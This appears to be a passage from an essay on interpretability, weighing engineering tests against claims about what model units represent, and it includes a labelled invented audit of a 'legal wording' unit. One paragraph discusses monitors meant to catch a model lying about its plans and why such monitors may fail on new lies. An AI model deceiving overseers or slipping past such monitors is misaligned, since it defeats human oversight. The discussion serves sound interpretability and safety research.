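Engineers may object that they don't need claims about representation. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, note that the two fields mean different things by "interpretability". He et al. suggest that the best measure of understanding in AI may be the ability to fix existing systems or train better ones. If changing one direction in a model's activity makes it less abusive, and a large trial on real conversations confirms this, a company can use the method without deciding whether the direction represents abuse. If the company uses the direction to monitor for abuse, it needs to know the monitor's error rates and the base rate of abuse.

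In such cases the engineers are right, provided they test on the inputs that matter. An explanation of a model can even be a poor guide to controlling it. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact in a language model did not reliably show where to edit it. Vilas and colleagues also concede that the safety benefits of this kind of research are still speculative, and that work on training data is more urgent.

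However, an effect in one experiment doesn't guarantee a reliable fix. He and colleagues give two reasons. The model may repair itself, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a fix that works for one set of inputs may fail for another. The probe that followed the prescribed answer instead of the secret bit illustrates this. No amount of testing on allies would have revealed that it fails on rivals, but someone who had asked what the probe was tracking could have foreseen the failure.

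The engineers' position is weakest when they can't sample the important cases. They can't measure how often a monitor catches a model lying about its plans if they have no known examples of such lies. To justify trusting the monitor, they then have to explain what it tracks and why it should still track that when the model lies about something new. An engineer who calls the monitor a "deception detector" is already relying on such an explanation.

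### An invented audit

In this invented example, a researcher tests 10,000 units in one layer of a small language model on 100 legal documents (contracts and court judgments) and 100 others. Unit 4,071 has an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, and the researcher concludes that it represents legal text.

The researcher can easily rule out chance by shuffling the labels of whole documents and repeating the search. Shuffling individual words would be wrong, because the 100,000 words come from only 200 independent documents. With shuffled labels, the best of 10,000 units scores above 0.68 in only about 5 per cent of searches. Comparison with random networks is a harder test. In 100 random copies of the network, the best unit averages 0.88 and never exceeds 0.91, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Training has improved the separation, but much of the separation probably comes from vocabulary. On 200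 new documents, the unit's score falls to 0.93, as we would expect after choosing the best of 10,000.

At a threshold fixed in advance, the unit is active for 184 of 200 new legal passages (92 per cent) and 120 of 10,000 others (1.2 per cent). If 1 per cent of ordinary text is legal, the unit will be active for 920 legal passages and 1,188 others in a sample of 100,000, so only about 44 per cent of the passages that activate it will be legal.

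The label "legal text" also predicts the strength of the unit's activity less well than a rival label, "the wording of contracts and judgments". On new passages, the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.55 for "legal text" and 0.74 for the rival. To distinguish between the two labels, the researcher writes 100 passages of each of four kinds, including a pancake recipe in the style of a contract.

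| Share of passages that activate the unit | Legal wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Legal content | 92% | 14% |
| Other content | 81% | 3% |

Wording makes a difference of 78 percentage points and content only 11, so the researcher adopts the rival label. A probe that uses the whole layer scores 0.99 for legal wording, with or without unit 4,071, so other units carry the information too. But when the researcher rotates the layer's axes at random, the best single axis scores only 0.80, so it is still reasonable to describe unit 4,071.

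Next, the researcher measures how strongly the model prefers "shall" to "will" after phrases such as "The tenant". The preference averages 4 points in legally worded passages and −1 in plain versions of the same passages, a gap of 5.

| Change to the legally worded passage | Effect on the preference for "shall" |
|---|---|
| Unit 4,071 takes its value from another legally worded passage | 0.0 |
| Unit 4,071 takes its value from the plain version | −0.9 |
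| Unit 4,071 and two backup units take their values from the plain version | −2.6 |
| A different unit with similar activity takes its value from the plain version | −0.1 |

Unit 4,071 alone accounts for 18 per cent of the gap, and the three units together account for 52 per cent. Replacing the values of all three leaves the model's accuracy on legal questions at 80 per cent. Replacing the values of another group of units lowers that accuracy to 62 per cent but hardly affects the preference for "shall". This double dissociation suggests that the model handles legal wording and legal knowledge at least partly separately.

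The researcher also runs the whole procedure on 20 small models with planted wording units and 20 without. It finds the units in 17 of the models that have them and gives false positives in 2 of those that don't, so a positive result multiplies the odds that a model has wording units by 8.5.

To test for error, the researcher writes 40 casual emails that open with a jokingly formal "Whereas". In 31 of them, the unit stays active and the model assigns too high a probability to "shall". Replacing the unit's value with one from an ordinary email improves the model's prediction of the next words. Because training rewards accurate predictions, the researcher has some basis, apart from the unit's activity, for calling the unit's state wrong. A critic who doesn't accept that training gives units a function can still reject this inference.

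When the researcher retrains the model from five other random starting points, a similar unit appears in three of the copies, so the evidence supports a claim about this model only. At most, it shows that unit 4,071 is one of at least three units that carry information about whether a passage has the wording of contracts and judgments, and that the model uses these units when choosing between "shall" and "will". Tentative evidence suggests that the unit can misrepresent whether a passage has that wording. The original claim that the unit represents legal text fails. Anyone who used it to find legal documents would miss 86 per cent of those in plain English and might well misclassify the pancake recipe as a contract.
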